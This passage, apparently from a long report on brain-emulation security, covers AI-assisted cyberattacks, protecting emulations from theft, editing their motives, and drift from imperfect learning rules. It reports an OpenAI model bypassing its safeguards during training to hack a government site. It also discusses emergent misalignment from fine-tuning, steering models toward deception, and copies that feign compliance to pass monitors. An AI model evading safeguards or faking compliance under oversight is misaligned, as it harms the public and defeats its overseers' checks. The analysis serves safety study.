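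OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a version from before the release, and that the public model has stricter safeguards. Such safeguards help for a time, but people can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, beyond the maker's control. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays as small as it is now, and is the same for attacks on networks like Zero Energy, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

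Real attacks have also become more serious. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, and TRT Haber reports that millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day. The government hasn't said who was responsible. In a case with no human attacker, an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

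### The case that defenders will catch up

AI can also find weaknesses for the people who need to fix them. In October 2026, AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. The Straits Times reports that governments and companies around the world shut down sites to protect them. This was disruptive, but many owners learned of the problem in time to act. The British government plans to pay for AI tools that look for similar flaws in critical infrastructure.

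Defenders have some lasting advantages over attackers. They can search their own source code for flaws before they release it, while an attacker often has to probe a finished system from outside. They can also rewrite old programs in safer languages, and for small programs they can prove mathematically that whole classes of error are absent. If AI makes this work easy, fewer flaws could remain, although a defender would still have to fix nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one.

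Much of today's insecurity also comes from neglect. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that exploits longstanding weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh recommended measures that he acknowledged were not new: disconnecting whatever doesn't need the internet, repairing flaws within hours, taking old systems offline and keeping tested backups.

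So ordinary computer networks in 2026 look more like the world in which Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be dangerous. But they asked whether insecurity is unavoidable, and the failures of organisations that ignored old advice don't answer that question. A data centre built for emulations could be far better defended than a benefits office, but it would also be a much more attractive target. By the 2040s both attackers and defenders would be using far better AI than today's, so this year's results are a weak guide to who will have the advantage.

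Haigh's advice to disconnect computers from the network would harm an emulation. Disconnecting a server that holds old records only makes them less convenient to use, but disconnecting the engineer would cut her off from her friends, the news and her only way to call for help. The operator could pass her calls through a simple, closely monitored link and block everything else, but isolating her completely would still be more secure.

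I would be too quick to drop openness on this evidence.

Keeping emulation software secret would stop honest outsiders from finding its faults, and it wouldn't protect the software from an intruder who can break into the developers' computers. The case for openness has weakened since 2014 mainly for the last stage, when anyone with the code, a stolen scan and a stolen computing cluster could run an emulation of the person scanned.

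### Encryption and secure chips

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file well. A thief who copies the engineer's backup without the key can't read it unless someone breaks the cipher decades later. But a processor needs the decrypted data to compute what her neurons do next, so an intruder inside the machine can read her data while she runs.

Homomorphic encryption would close that gap by letting a computer work on data that it can't read. Given the encrypted forms of 4 and 5, for example, it can produce the encrypted form of 9 without learning any of the three numbers. But running an emulation this way would be slow, because a model neuron fires when its input passes a threshold, and such comparisons are slow on encrypted numbers. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) quotes a commenter who says he built an encrypted neural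 network for the US Department of Defense. He complained that the method either restricts the mathematics or "takes a million years".

That complaint is anonymous and five years old, and the method has become faster since, but a slowdown of between a thousand and a million times is still a reasonable rough range. Hardware that could otherwise run the engineer at natural speed would take six weeks to run one hour of her life at a thousandfold slowdown, and 114 years at a millionfold slowdown. Even at a thousandfold slowdown, the operator would need about a thousand times as many chips to restore natural speed, which is half the world's stock on the memo's central estimate.

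Homomorphic encryption would protect the emulated engineer's secrets better than it would protect her from mistreatment. In many versions, anyone can encrypt new inputs, though only the holder of the key can read the results. A thief could therefore feed her whatever experiences he liked, and she might live through them even though he couldn't read her responses.

Program obfuscation, a more ambitious defense, would scramble an emulation's program so thoroughly that a thief could run it but couldn't see how it worked or change it in any useful way. The emulation could then keep a private virtual home inside the program and control what entered it. Rough estimates put the slowdown at about ten billion times, so one second of thought would take over 300 years. Better methods may reduce this enormously. But even perfect obfuscation on an ordinary computer wouldn't stop a thief from restarting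 the emulation from a saved state.

Any protection has to be in place before the theft. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) considers whether people inside a simulation could use cryptography to hide information from those running it. The simulators could pause the simulation, take the information before it was encrypted, and process it some other way. A captive emulation who tried to encrypt her own thoughts would have the same problem.

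Tamper-resistant chips are much closer to practical use. They decrypt data only inside the chip, and some erase their keys if opened. The H100 already has a mode that shields a program from the machine's owner, usually with a modest loss of speed. An emulation could request a signed statement from each chip of what it was running, and refuse to start on any chip that couldn't supply one.

She would have to trust the manufacturer, its suppliers, all 20,000 chips and the links between them. Researchers have broken the security of several chips of this kind, usually with physical access, which a thief who runs the data centre would have. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the brain, describes how someone who disables a chip's isolation may be able to steal credentials and use them to forge the signed statements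 that are supposed to prove the chip is sound. Because one failure can lead to the next, the survey recommends several layers of defence.

A small trusted device could also help to prevent unauthorised copying and restarts. It would number and sign each input to the emulation, and never sign two different inputs for the same moment. The emulation's program would reject any unsigned input, so a thief couldn't try a second conversation from the same saved state. This works only if the thief can't remove the check. It would also make legitimate backups harder to use, because the device couldn't distinguish restoring someone after a fire from restarting someone who had refused a demand.

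### Split keys and self-erasure

An emulation could divide the key to her file among several people. In the usual method, the key is a number $s$, and a computer hides it in a random polynomial. If any three of five people are to be able to recover it, the polynomial is

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are random numbers, and the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers so that the shares give nothing away. Each person receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and therefore $s$, while two reveal nothing about it.

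Suppose the engineer gives shares to her sister, a lawyer, a bank, a court and a friend abroad. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting each share, independently of the others, he has a 0.9 percent chance of getting at least three. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of losing a share, the chance that too few remain to restart her is also 0.9 percent. Splitting the shares this way is cheap and works with today's computers. The risk of theft is much higher if all five holders use the same software, because a single flaw like those in PHP could expose every share at once.

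Splitting the key protects the engineer mainly while she is switched off, because once the holders combine their shares to start her, the complete key exists on some machine. Several computers can instead compute on separate pieces of the data without combining them, but they have to exchange messages at nearly every stage. If the computers were in different cities for safety, she would again run at a hundredth of natural speed at best.

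An emulation with the power to erase herself could use it as a last resort if she were stolen. Doing so would deny the thief that copy's work and spare the copy further suffering. But the thief can start another copy from the file, and if he can edit her program, he can remove the power altogether. Self-erasure therefore does little unless it also destroys something he can't replace, such as the only key for decrypting the file, held in a tamper-resistant chip. Destroying the key would kill her if she has no other backup.

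An emulation might also use it in a moment of despair that a biological person would have survived. An enemy who couldn't steal the emulation might be able to murder her by faking a break-in. Requiring a delay or the agreement of two trusted friends would reduce both dangers, but would give a real thief more time.

For the near future, the most promising combination seems to be ordinary encryption for backups, split keys, secure chips to run the emulation, and strict limits on outgoing data. None of these measures protects the emulation from an operator who designed the system to give himself access.

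### How it differs from stealing an AI model

AI companies face much the same problem with their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. He can run the model as often as his hardware allows and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Because the company still has its own copy, it may never notice the theft. The same locks, limits on network traffic and staff checks help protect both weights and emulations, so emulation projects could adopt whatever works for AI companies.

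Stolen AI model weights lose much of their value quickly, because better models appear every few months and open ones follow. A person's secrets can stay valuable much longer. The engineer can change her passwords after a theft, but the copy would still know about the power grid, what her sister told her in confidence and how to sound like her on the phone. A thief could use the copy to deceive her relatives, or threaten to hurt it unless they paid. They might pay even if they doubted that it was conscious, since they would hear her voice asking for help.

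Stolen emulations would also be harder to recover than stolen AI model weights, which the police can delete without harming anyone. If the police found a thousand stolen copies of an engineer, cutting the power could kill every copy whose current state the thief hadn't saved. They would have to seize the building with the computers still running, or pause each copy and preserve its file, while the thief might threaten to delete them all. Any copies they saved would be people with the same name and husband but no money, and somebody would have to decide who paid for the hardware to keep them alive.

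## How an emulation's motives could be changed on purpose

A thief who has the engineer's file and a computer to run it still has to get her to help him. If bribes and lies fail, he could try motive editing, which means deliberately changing what an emulation wants, or how it feels, by altering its program. This could remove even an emulation's loyalties, which a human prisoner may keep after losing everything else.

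Nobody can yet try changing an emulated person's motives, so the evidence comes from cases where drugs or tumours changed what living people wanted, and from AI models whose behaviour changed after a little extra training.

### Bostrom's digital drugs

Nick Bostrom proposed editing an emulation's motives as a safety measure. Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI that far exceeds human ability, is about how to give such a system acceptable goals. Some of the methods he considers require designers to understand and control a system's inner workings in detail. The makers of an emulation could not do this, because they would have copied a brain without fully understanding it. But an emulation starts with human goals, which its makers could adjust before increasing its intelligence. Bostrom calls this adjustment "emulation modulation".

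Bostrom's main example of a tool is the digital equivalent of a psychoactive drug. Doctors can already use real drugs to alter people's motivation to a limited extent, and he expects digital versions to be more specific and predictable. Researchers could reach any part of an emulated brain directly, and controlled experiments would be much easier. They could start two copies from the same file, give one of them the drug and put both through the same day. A trial on biological patients needs many volunteers because no two are alike, and researchers can't restore a volunteer to their exact state before the drug.

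Bostrom also describes how a careful project could test a risky change on a few copies first. His example is a boost to intelligence, but the procedure would work for a drug too. A panel of unaltered copies studies the altered ones, and the rest receive the change only if the panel finds no sign of corruption. Corrupted copies get no further boosts and no part in important decisions. The panel may misjudge copies cleverer than its members, and a copy with something to hide can behave well while being watched. Bostrom therefore wants the unaltered copies to keep checking the altered ones long after the change, with the option of reversing it.

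He leaves open whether modulation could be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as its intelligence grew far beyond human level. The host of an online reading group that discussed the chapter in 2015 was more doubtful. People who design AI from scratch worry about subtle errors in its goals that might show up only in unusual situations, and a drug seems too imprecise to correct those. The host thought that by the time anyone had a drug that precise, people would probably understand values well enough for the whole problem to be minor.

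This is a good objection to relying on drugs to produce a trustworthy superintelligence, but it offers the engineer little comfort. A thief who only wants her to list the weak points of the power grid doesn't need her to have perfect values in every situation.

### Why a safe emulation could be anyone's servant

Suppose a well-meaning project wants its emulations to accept being switched off and to follow lawful instructions. It develops a simulated drug that makes them more willing to defer to whoever is in charge. The drug changes how neurons respond to one another, and it works the same way whether or not the person in charge holds power legitimately. After a coup, the same emulations would defer to the new operator. Anyone who stole the recipe could also use it on their own emulations.

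The project could try to strengthen compassion instead, so that its emulations would refuse to cause a blackout no matter who asked. But researchers who know how to strengthen compassion have probably also learned how to weaken it. Obedience is also easier to test than compassion. An operator can see within an hour whether an emulation did as she was told, but finding out whether she is good might require exposing her to a wide range of temptations over several years.

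Bostrom also saw that experiments on the motives of emulations raise serious ethical problems, not all of which a consent form would settle. Rules or scruples might slow the careful teams. Emulations might then become very powerful before anyone had properly studied how to adjust their goals, or less scrupulous teams might take the lead. If the careful teams relaxed their rules, they would themselves do the harm the rules were meant to prevent. They could share their results to keep up, but the careless teams would then have those results too.

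### Drugs, circuits and selection

An operator could edit motives in at least three ways, which require very different amounts of knowledge.

A global change acts on the whole brain at once, as a hormone or a drug does. For example, the operator might strengthen the effect of dopamine at every receptor of one type. The operator doesn't need to know how the brain produces a motive, because doctors have learned by trial what many drugs do to people. But the emulation has to include the chemistry the drug acts on. If the model had no dopamine receptors, the operator would need a cruder change, such as making all neurons of one kind fire more easily. Global changes also have side effects, because the brain uses the same few chemicals for many purposes. Dopamine affects movement and learning as well as desire.

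A local change alters chosen circuits. The operator might use one to weaken the engineer's attachment to her country without affecting her knowledge of its power grid. To do this, the operator would need to know which neurons support the attachment, and nobody has mapped these for any human loyalty.

The operator could try to make one by silencing a group of neurons, talking to the engineer for an hour and moving on to the next group. With 86 billion neurons in groups of a million, that is 86,000 conversations. They would cost about $690 million on the 2026 memo's hardware figures, with the emulation running at five times natural speed, or $2.6 million at the $30 hourly rent implied by Carlsmith's estimate. The search could still fail if many groups support the same loyalty and each can make up for the loss of another, because silencing them one at a time would then reveal none of them.

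Selection can change an emulation's motives without a functional map of the brain or pharmacology. The operator starts many copies, makes small random changes to each, keeps the one who complies most, and repeats the process with new copies of her.

Suppose each round uses 100 copies, and the random changes shift compliance up or down along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. If the gains add up from round to round, compliance after $r$ rounds has risen by about

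$$2.5\,\sigma\, r$$

A trait unrelated to compliance, such as skill at reading circuit diagrams, drifts at random, so after $r$ rounds it has typically moved by only $\sqrt{r}$ times the effect of one round. After 100 rounds, compliance has moved by 250 times the effect of a typical single change, and the unrelated trait has moved by about ten times that effect.

The operator only needs to be able to copy, alter and test emulations. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and they had to wait years for each generation. The hundred rounds require 10,000 one-hour tests, which one emulation running at five times natural speed could finish in twelve weeks. The tests would cost $80 million on the memo's figures, or $300,000 at $30 an hour.

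The calculation makes the operator's task look easier than it would be with a real brain. Random changes probably damage skills more often than they leave them intact, so the operator would also have to test the engineer's skills and discard copies who had lost them. Compliance may also be all or nothing. If every copy in the first round refuses with equal firmness, the operator can't tell which one to keep, though it might look for smaller signs, such as a longer pause before a copy says no.

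The hardest part is testing whether a copy is willing to help. A copy who works out what the operator wants may pretend to comply while planning to sabotage the work, and the operator could check only part of what she did, as with any captive worker. If the operator keeps only the copies that pass, selection could gradually make them better at lying rather than more willing to help.

### How fragile a mind is

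All three methods would be easier if small changes to a brain could produce large changes in motive. A participant in the 2015 reading group argued that they could, and said that a pill or two, or a tumour smaller than a toe, would be enough to turn Gandhi against pacifism. Brains withstand a lot of damage because they have spare capacity and can reorganise themselves, but those defences evolved against things that happen to animals, such as ageing and internal bleeding. The operator of an emulation could make changes that no animal ever faced, such as instantly doubling the strength of one class of synapse throughout the brain. The participant feared that people would alter minds in this way without meaning to.

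The reply is that people keep their characters through concussion, anaesthesia and medicines that their ancestors never took. A deep loyalty may also rest on thousands of memories and on reasons that the person can restate, so that weakening any one of them changes little. If evolution produced a general stability and not just defences against particular injuries, it might also protect an emulation's character against many software changes.

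The pill and the tumour both have real counterparts.

### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, for Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, in which they gamble, shop or eat compulsively or become preoccupied with sex. In the DOMINION study, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for these disorders in 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the researchers picked patients at random from those with scheduled clinic visits and interviewed each one. A manufacturer supported the study, which is a reason to doubt that it exaggerates the harm.

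The medical news site MDedge reported the rates that the team first presented at a conference:

| Disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Since the researchers saw each patient only once, these figures alone can't show that the drug came before the disorder. Doctors may also prescribe agonists to patients who were already more at risk. A later French study helps with both problems because it followed 411 patients over time. About 45 percent developed a disorder within five years, according to MDedge. The disorders were more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse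 Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports rates in Luxembourg close to DOMINION's, at 15.4 percent with an agonist and 6.9 percent without. Among the patients followed for two years, the disorders became more frequent in those on the drug.

A chemical change can therefore give people strong new desires while they can still hold a conversation and recognise their families. The same should be true of an emulation that models dopamine accurately. A patient who notices the change can ask a doctor to stop the drug, whereas an emulation would depend on its operator to stop the change.

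The rates carry over less well, because all these patients had a disease that damages the brain's dopamine system, and a healthy person's emulation might respond differently. The response also depended on character. In a Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, those with the disorders had more often been impulsive before they fell ill. The drugs strengthened appetites that most people already have to some degree. Nothing in these studies suggests that an agonist could make someone loyal to a stranger or willing to betray her country, unless perhaps it led her into gambling debts that gave her a reason to do so.

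### The teacher with a tumour

A 40-year-old American schoolteacher began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* reports that the urges faded after surgeons removed it. The urges returned when the tumour grew back (Pernu and Elzein, 2020, *From Neuroscience to Law*), so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

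It is less clear what the tumour did to him. Jeffrey Burns, one of his neurologists, thought it might have released urges he already had. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases of sexual behaviour towards children after brain disease or injury, including this one. Most of the patients had become impulsive in other ways too. Some stole, overate or could no longer manage money. Joyal concluded that the damage had usually weakened their restraint or increased their sexual drive in general, rather than given them a new sexual interest. But of the 26 patients whose earlier history was known, only five had shown such an interest before. He also noted that the vast majority of people with neurological disorders never abuse a child.

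Most of the patients in Joyal's cases would have made poor servants, because people who can't control their impulses are also hard for an employer to control. One case is closer to what an operator would want. A 59-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, who had undergone brain surgery and was taking a dopamine agonist, became sexually compulsive. He still did very well on tests of attention and planning, and his loss of restraint seemed confined to one part of his life.

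An operator could not learn from these cases which part of an emulation to damage. *Acquired Pedophilia*, a set of expert consensus guidelines, lists damage in the frontal cortex, the hypothalamus, the hippocampus and several other places. Recent work suggests that these sites may all belong to one network, but nobody knows how the damage produces the behaviour. An operator might weaken an emulation's restraint by interfering somewhere in that network. That could work on an engineer who was already tempted by the money, but it would do little to one who had no wish to talk.

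### What would settle the argument

Both sides of the fragility argument can cite this evidence. A drug or a tumour changed what some people wanted, while most people with similar drugs or diseases kept their characters. But each patient's brain went through one unplanned change, and an operator could try thousands on the same brain. If 999 out of a thousand alterations left the engineer's loyalties intact, her mind might seem robust, but the operator would keep the one copy whose loyalties had changed. Robustness to accidents protects her from this kind of search only if alterations that change her loyalties and spare her skills are extremely rare or don't exist.

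Researchers could measure how easily motives can be changed without damaging abilities in an emulated animal long before anyone emulates a person. They could start with an emulated mouse that cares for her pups and can find her way through a maze, make thousands of random alterations of different sizes, and count how many stop her caring for the pups without impairing her navigation. If almost every alteration that ended the caring also left her lost in the maze, that would favour the view that minds are robust. If many left her a good navigator who ignored her pups, that would support the fragility argument, and selection would be a serious danger to emulated people. A mouse can't rehearse her reasons for caring, so the result might overstate how easily a person's loyalties would change. The experiment would also teach researchers how to edit motives.

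### What fine-tuning does to AI models

Developers already change how AI models behave by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, so the intention the examples implied mattered more than the code.

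Other narrow training data can do the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent.

A model's behavior can also be changed without new training, by altering its internal activity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm and deception. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time by strengthening single patterns, and brought the rate in misaligned models back almost to normal by adjusting such patterns. This is a local change in the sense used above, and because it works in both directions, a technique meant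 to make emulations safe might also be used to make them dangerous.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is and what causes it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that earlier demonstrations may overestimate its robustness. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model already contains, others that the model learns the intent behind the examples, and others that the training process itself is responsible.

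If the explanation is that the model had already learned a bad character, the comparison with emulations is weaker. A language model learns from the writing of huge numbers of people, and Vetter and colleagues traced the harmful patterns back to web pages full of villains and domination. The engineer has read about villains too, but she has spent her life being one person, so changing one of her motives might not bring out a different character.

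Two lessons from AI models probably apply to emulations. First, operators might edit an emulation's motives before neuroscience can explain them, just as developers learned to shift the conduct of AI models before anyone could explain why the methods worked. Second, an edit aimed at one motive may change others. For example, an operator who made the engineer willing to sabotage a power grid might also make her willing to sabotage him.

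### When the altered system is a person who would have refused

An AI model that refuses to help with an attack does so because its maker trained it to. Removing that refusal endangers the public and undoes the maker's work. The engineer's refusal comes from her own life. Removing it also endangers the public, and if she is conscious, it wrongs her too, even if the change makes her happier.

The engineer might not complain afterwards. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Qualia Computing, 2017) reproduces a passage arguing that nobody could infer how emulated workers feel from how they live, because digital drugs or surgery could so easily adjust their mood. If an inspector found the engineer hard at work for her captor, the engineer might say that she loved the job and had agreed to every change. She might be sincere, but her consent would be worth no more than that of Emma, the emulation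 in Bradley and Saad's story, for the same reason.

The inspector would do better to ask an earlier version of the emulation. If a trusted friend holds a copy of the original file, someone can run it, explain the proposed change and ask what she thinks. Victims of ordinary brainwashing have never had this safeguard, but it works only if the friend's copy is genuine and somebody pays to run it.

An inspector could also check for tampering by replaying part of her life. If emulations are deterministic, a copy that starts from Monday's saved state and receives the same inputs should reach exactly the state the operator saved on Tuesday. A mismatch would show that something other than experience had changed her. Replaying a day would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would probably check only a random sample of days. They would also need a record of her inputs that the operator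 couldn't forge.

Courts would have to decide who is to blame for what an altered emulation does. Pernu and Elzein argue that evidence about the brain can reduce a defendant's guilt when there are independent grounds for thinking that something interfered with her control over her actions. The patients in Joyal's review fit that idea fairly well, since they seem to have lost control while still knowing right from wrong. A skilfully edited engineer, however, would have full control and would plan the blackout calmly, for reasons she accepted, with no urge to resist. A court that looked only for loss of control would convict her, even though the operator had chosen her reasons.

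Motive editing would also make it harder to trust emulations whom nobody has altered. People change their minds about their countries, employers and friends without being edited. But if the engineer told her sister that she now saw the other side's point of view, her sister would have to wonder whether someone had edited the engineer's motives.

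## How an imperfect copy could drift from the person scanned

If the engineer's program reproduced some of her brain's workings slightly wrong, she could wake up with the values she had before the scan and lose them over the following years, even if nobody edited her or intended the change.

People who see emulation as a safer kind of AGI assume that an emulation has human values from the start, which is true only if the copy is accurate. A copy that stays accurate for an afternoon can pass an interview, but it would need to stay accurate for years to be trusted with authority over a laboratory or a ministry.

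### Errors that show within seconds

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, sorts the brain's processes by how long they take. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Use can strengthen or weaken a synapse for up to a few seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and synapses grow or disappear over days to weeks. The slower processes involve more molecular machinery.

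According to the memo, fast signalling is fairly robust, because patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. These cases show that a brain can manage without some of its parts. But an emulation is more likely to have the same small error in every neuron of one type, and brains cope much worse with that. A general anaesthetic, for example, quickly makes a patient unconscious by changing how some ion channels respond, without removing any neurons.

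Such errors are at least easy to notice. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of a simulation whose time steps are too long, which can make neurons fire in unison when real ones would not. The effect fades as the steps get shorter, so engineers can check for it by running the same file with steps half as long, which takes about twice as much computation. Other mistakes in fast signalling would probably show up on the first day too, as slurred speech or a seizure.

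Mistakes in the scan fall somewhere in between. If the tracing software misses synapses, the emulation may lose memories, which Linssen and Koene compare to retrograde amnesia (the loss of memories from before an injury). The engineer would soon notice that she couldn't remember her wedding, but she might never realize she had forgotten why she distrusted a former colleague.

### Errors in the update rules

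On her first day as an emulation, an engineer thinks with copies of the synapses her biological brain formed. From then on, the program's update rules determine which experiences change her synapses and by how much. After 20 years, those rules would have shaped much of what she believed about her work and the people around her.

The memo argues that slightly wrong rules wouldn't necessarily make an emulation incoherent. It expects something more like the effect of taking a drug for years: recognisably the same person, with changes in how she learns, controls her emotions and behaves. The memo supports this with four examples of how molecular changes affect people:

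- SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, alter how people process emotions.
- Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories.
- A change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, affects cognitive style.
- Lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes new memories last.

COMT is probably the weakest example, because researchers dispute how much the variant matters. Linssen and Koene also associate the variant with better working memory, but they add that studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. This suggests that one wrong molecule would usually make little difference. But an emulation could easily get hundreds wrong, and Linssen and Koene warn that small effects may interact.

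The drug examples are mixed evidence too. Many people take SSRIs for years, and their families still recognise them. Benzodiazepines act mainly on receptors that carry fast signals, so they show that an error in fast signalling can also damage learning. The two kinds of error are therefore less distinct than the memo suggests.

The comparison with drugs may also understate the risk. A patient can stop taking a drug, and the body breaks down what is left, but wrong update rules would act on every experience for as long as the emulation ran. According to the memo, these rules might also push the emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

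To get the rules right, researchers would need a huge set of measurements, each recording how a neuron of a given type and state changes over a given time in response to given inputs. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. However, the memo suggests that researchers might have to work out the rules only once, because most differences between people probably lie in their wiring.

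But if every emulation used the same rules, they would all inherit the same mistakes. Scanning several unrelated people so that their emulations can watch one another is a good precaution against one bad character. It would work much less well against a shared error that slowly made all of them more ruthless. None would stand out, so biological humans would have to do some of the watching.

### A change too slow to test for

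Suppose the engineer's update rules make her slightly too trusting. Each day they shift her by $b$ standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ on a trait), while ordinary experience undoes a fraction $k$ of whatever shift has built up. After $n$ days, the total shift is

$$x_n = \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - (1-k)^n\right)$$

If both $b$ and $k$ are 0.001, her trust in others changes as follows:

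| Subjective time | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.007 |
| 1 year | 0.31 |
| 3 years | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 0.97 |

If she started out average, after ten years she would be more trusting than about five people in six. No questionnaire could detect the change after a week, because people's answers vary far more from one sitting to the next. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on $k$. The shift would never exceed a tenth of a standard deviation if experience corrected her ten times as strongly, but it would keep growing if experience didn't correct her at all.

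After ten years, testers could measure how much more trusting the emulation had become, but would struggle to explain why. The engineer might have changed in the same way in her biological brain, and nobody can check because the scan destroyed it. Comparing the emulation with other people of her age and profession might reveal a large error common to many emulations, but it wouldn't show whether she would have become more trusting.

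Linssen and Koene propose a broad set of tests, including mazes, memory exercises, planning puzzles and questions about the person's own past. The emulation should match the original's results, even where they are poor, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. They call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also expect uploading itself to change a person's needs, desires and goals, which would confuse any later comparison. Partly for this reason, they suggest testing an emulation immediately after the upload. Such early tests would catch many mistakes in the scan and in fast signalling, but they would miss wrong update rules, which would not yet have had time to take effect.

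The historian Bess raises a deeper objection in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. He compares a single brain scan to a recording of one millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and argues that an accurate copy would require records of a brain's activity over many years. Copying memories probably doesn't require that much, since a brain's current wiring contains traces of its past. The objection is stronger when applied to the rules by which a brain changes, which one scan may not reveal. A volunteer could take the same tests every year for a decade before the scan, so that testers would at least know how quickly she learned, forgot and changed her mind.

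A better experiment would use animals. One reader of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that any sensible project would emulate flies, mice and perhaps small primates first, and would check each with a set of tests. Laboratory mice of one inbred strain are almost genetically identical, so researchers could scan one and keep its littermates alive for comparison. If the emulated mouse ran at five times natural speed, researchers could follow it through a two-year life in about five months. But the memo's optimistic schedule allows only two to four months for the entire mouse stage, including the scan.

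A lifelike mouse would be strong evidence that the basic rules were right. It would be weaker evidence about changes in a person's judgement over decades, because these would show up in things a mouse lacks, such as a career or political opinions. Researchers are still far from being able to run even the mouse test. The memo describes BAAIWorm, a simulated roundworm, as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. Its synapses don't change, so it can crawl but can't learn, and researchers can't use it to check whether simulated learning is correct.

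Testing a human emulation over ten subjective years would take two calendar years at five times natural speed and, by the memo's hardware estimate, cost about $700 million. It would also take up ten years of the emulated person's life.

Operators would have a financial reason to skip such tests and accept a less accurate model. Shorter time steps, more precise numbers and extra chemistry all cost more. Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to sell emulations of different quality at different prices. They warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a quality could damage it, and suggest that its operator could then be liable. But the emulation might not know it had a claim. The operator could switch it to a cheaper model without telling it, and it would have to assess its own judgement using the mind that model had altered.

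### Human for thirty seconds

A project that couldn't measure the update rules might use machine learning to find a substitute. It could put trainable components in place of each neuron's learning machinery, then adjust them until the whole program learned well. Fly researchers already do something like this on a smaller scale. The LessWrong essay cites two 2024 models of parts of the fly's nervous system, one with parameters trained on a task and the other with parameters trained on behaviour.

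The essay argues that the same method in a human emulation would produce something capable but less human. A network can learn well in many ways, but few resemble the engineer's. Scoring a program on whether it solves a problem is also much easier than scoring it on whether it changes its mind as a particular woman would have. Training would therefore improve the program's abilities faster than its likeness to her. In the essay's hypothetical example, a copy is just like a human for about 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as it applies learning rules that no human brain uses.

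Suppose the engineer is that copy. For the first 30 seconds, nearly everything she does depends on her scanned wiring and fast signalling. She recognises her sister, makes a family joke and says, sincerely, that she would never help anyone attack the power grid. Ten minutes later, her memory of the conversation depends on what the substitute rules have stored.

The next week, she hides a mistake from a colleague and gets away with it. The biological engineer might have felt guilty and been less likely to do it again. Rules trained for success at tasks might instead strengthen whatever led her to hide the mistake, because hiding it worked. After a few hundred episodes like this, she could be lying habitually while still accurately remembering the honest life she had before. Her sister might still trust her because of those memories.

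The project could instead train the rules to imitate people, by recording how thousands of volunteers learn over several months and penalising any difference from those recordings. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough. Language models imitate human writing fairly well without working as a brain does. A program that matches people in familiar situations may also not match them in new ones, and almost every situation would be new in some way for an emulation.

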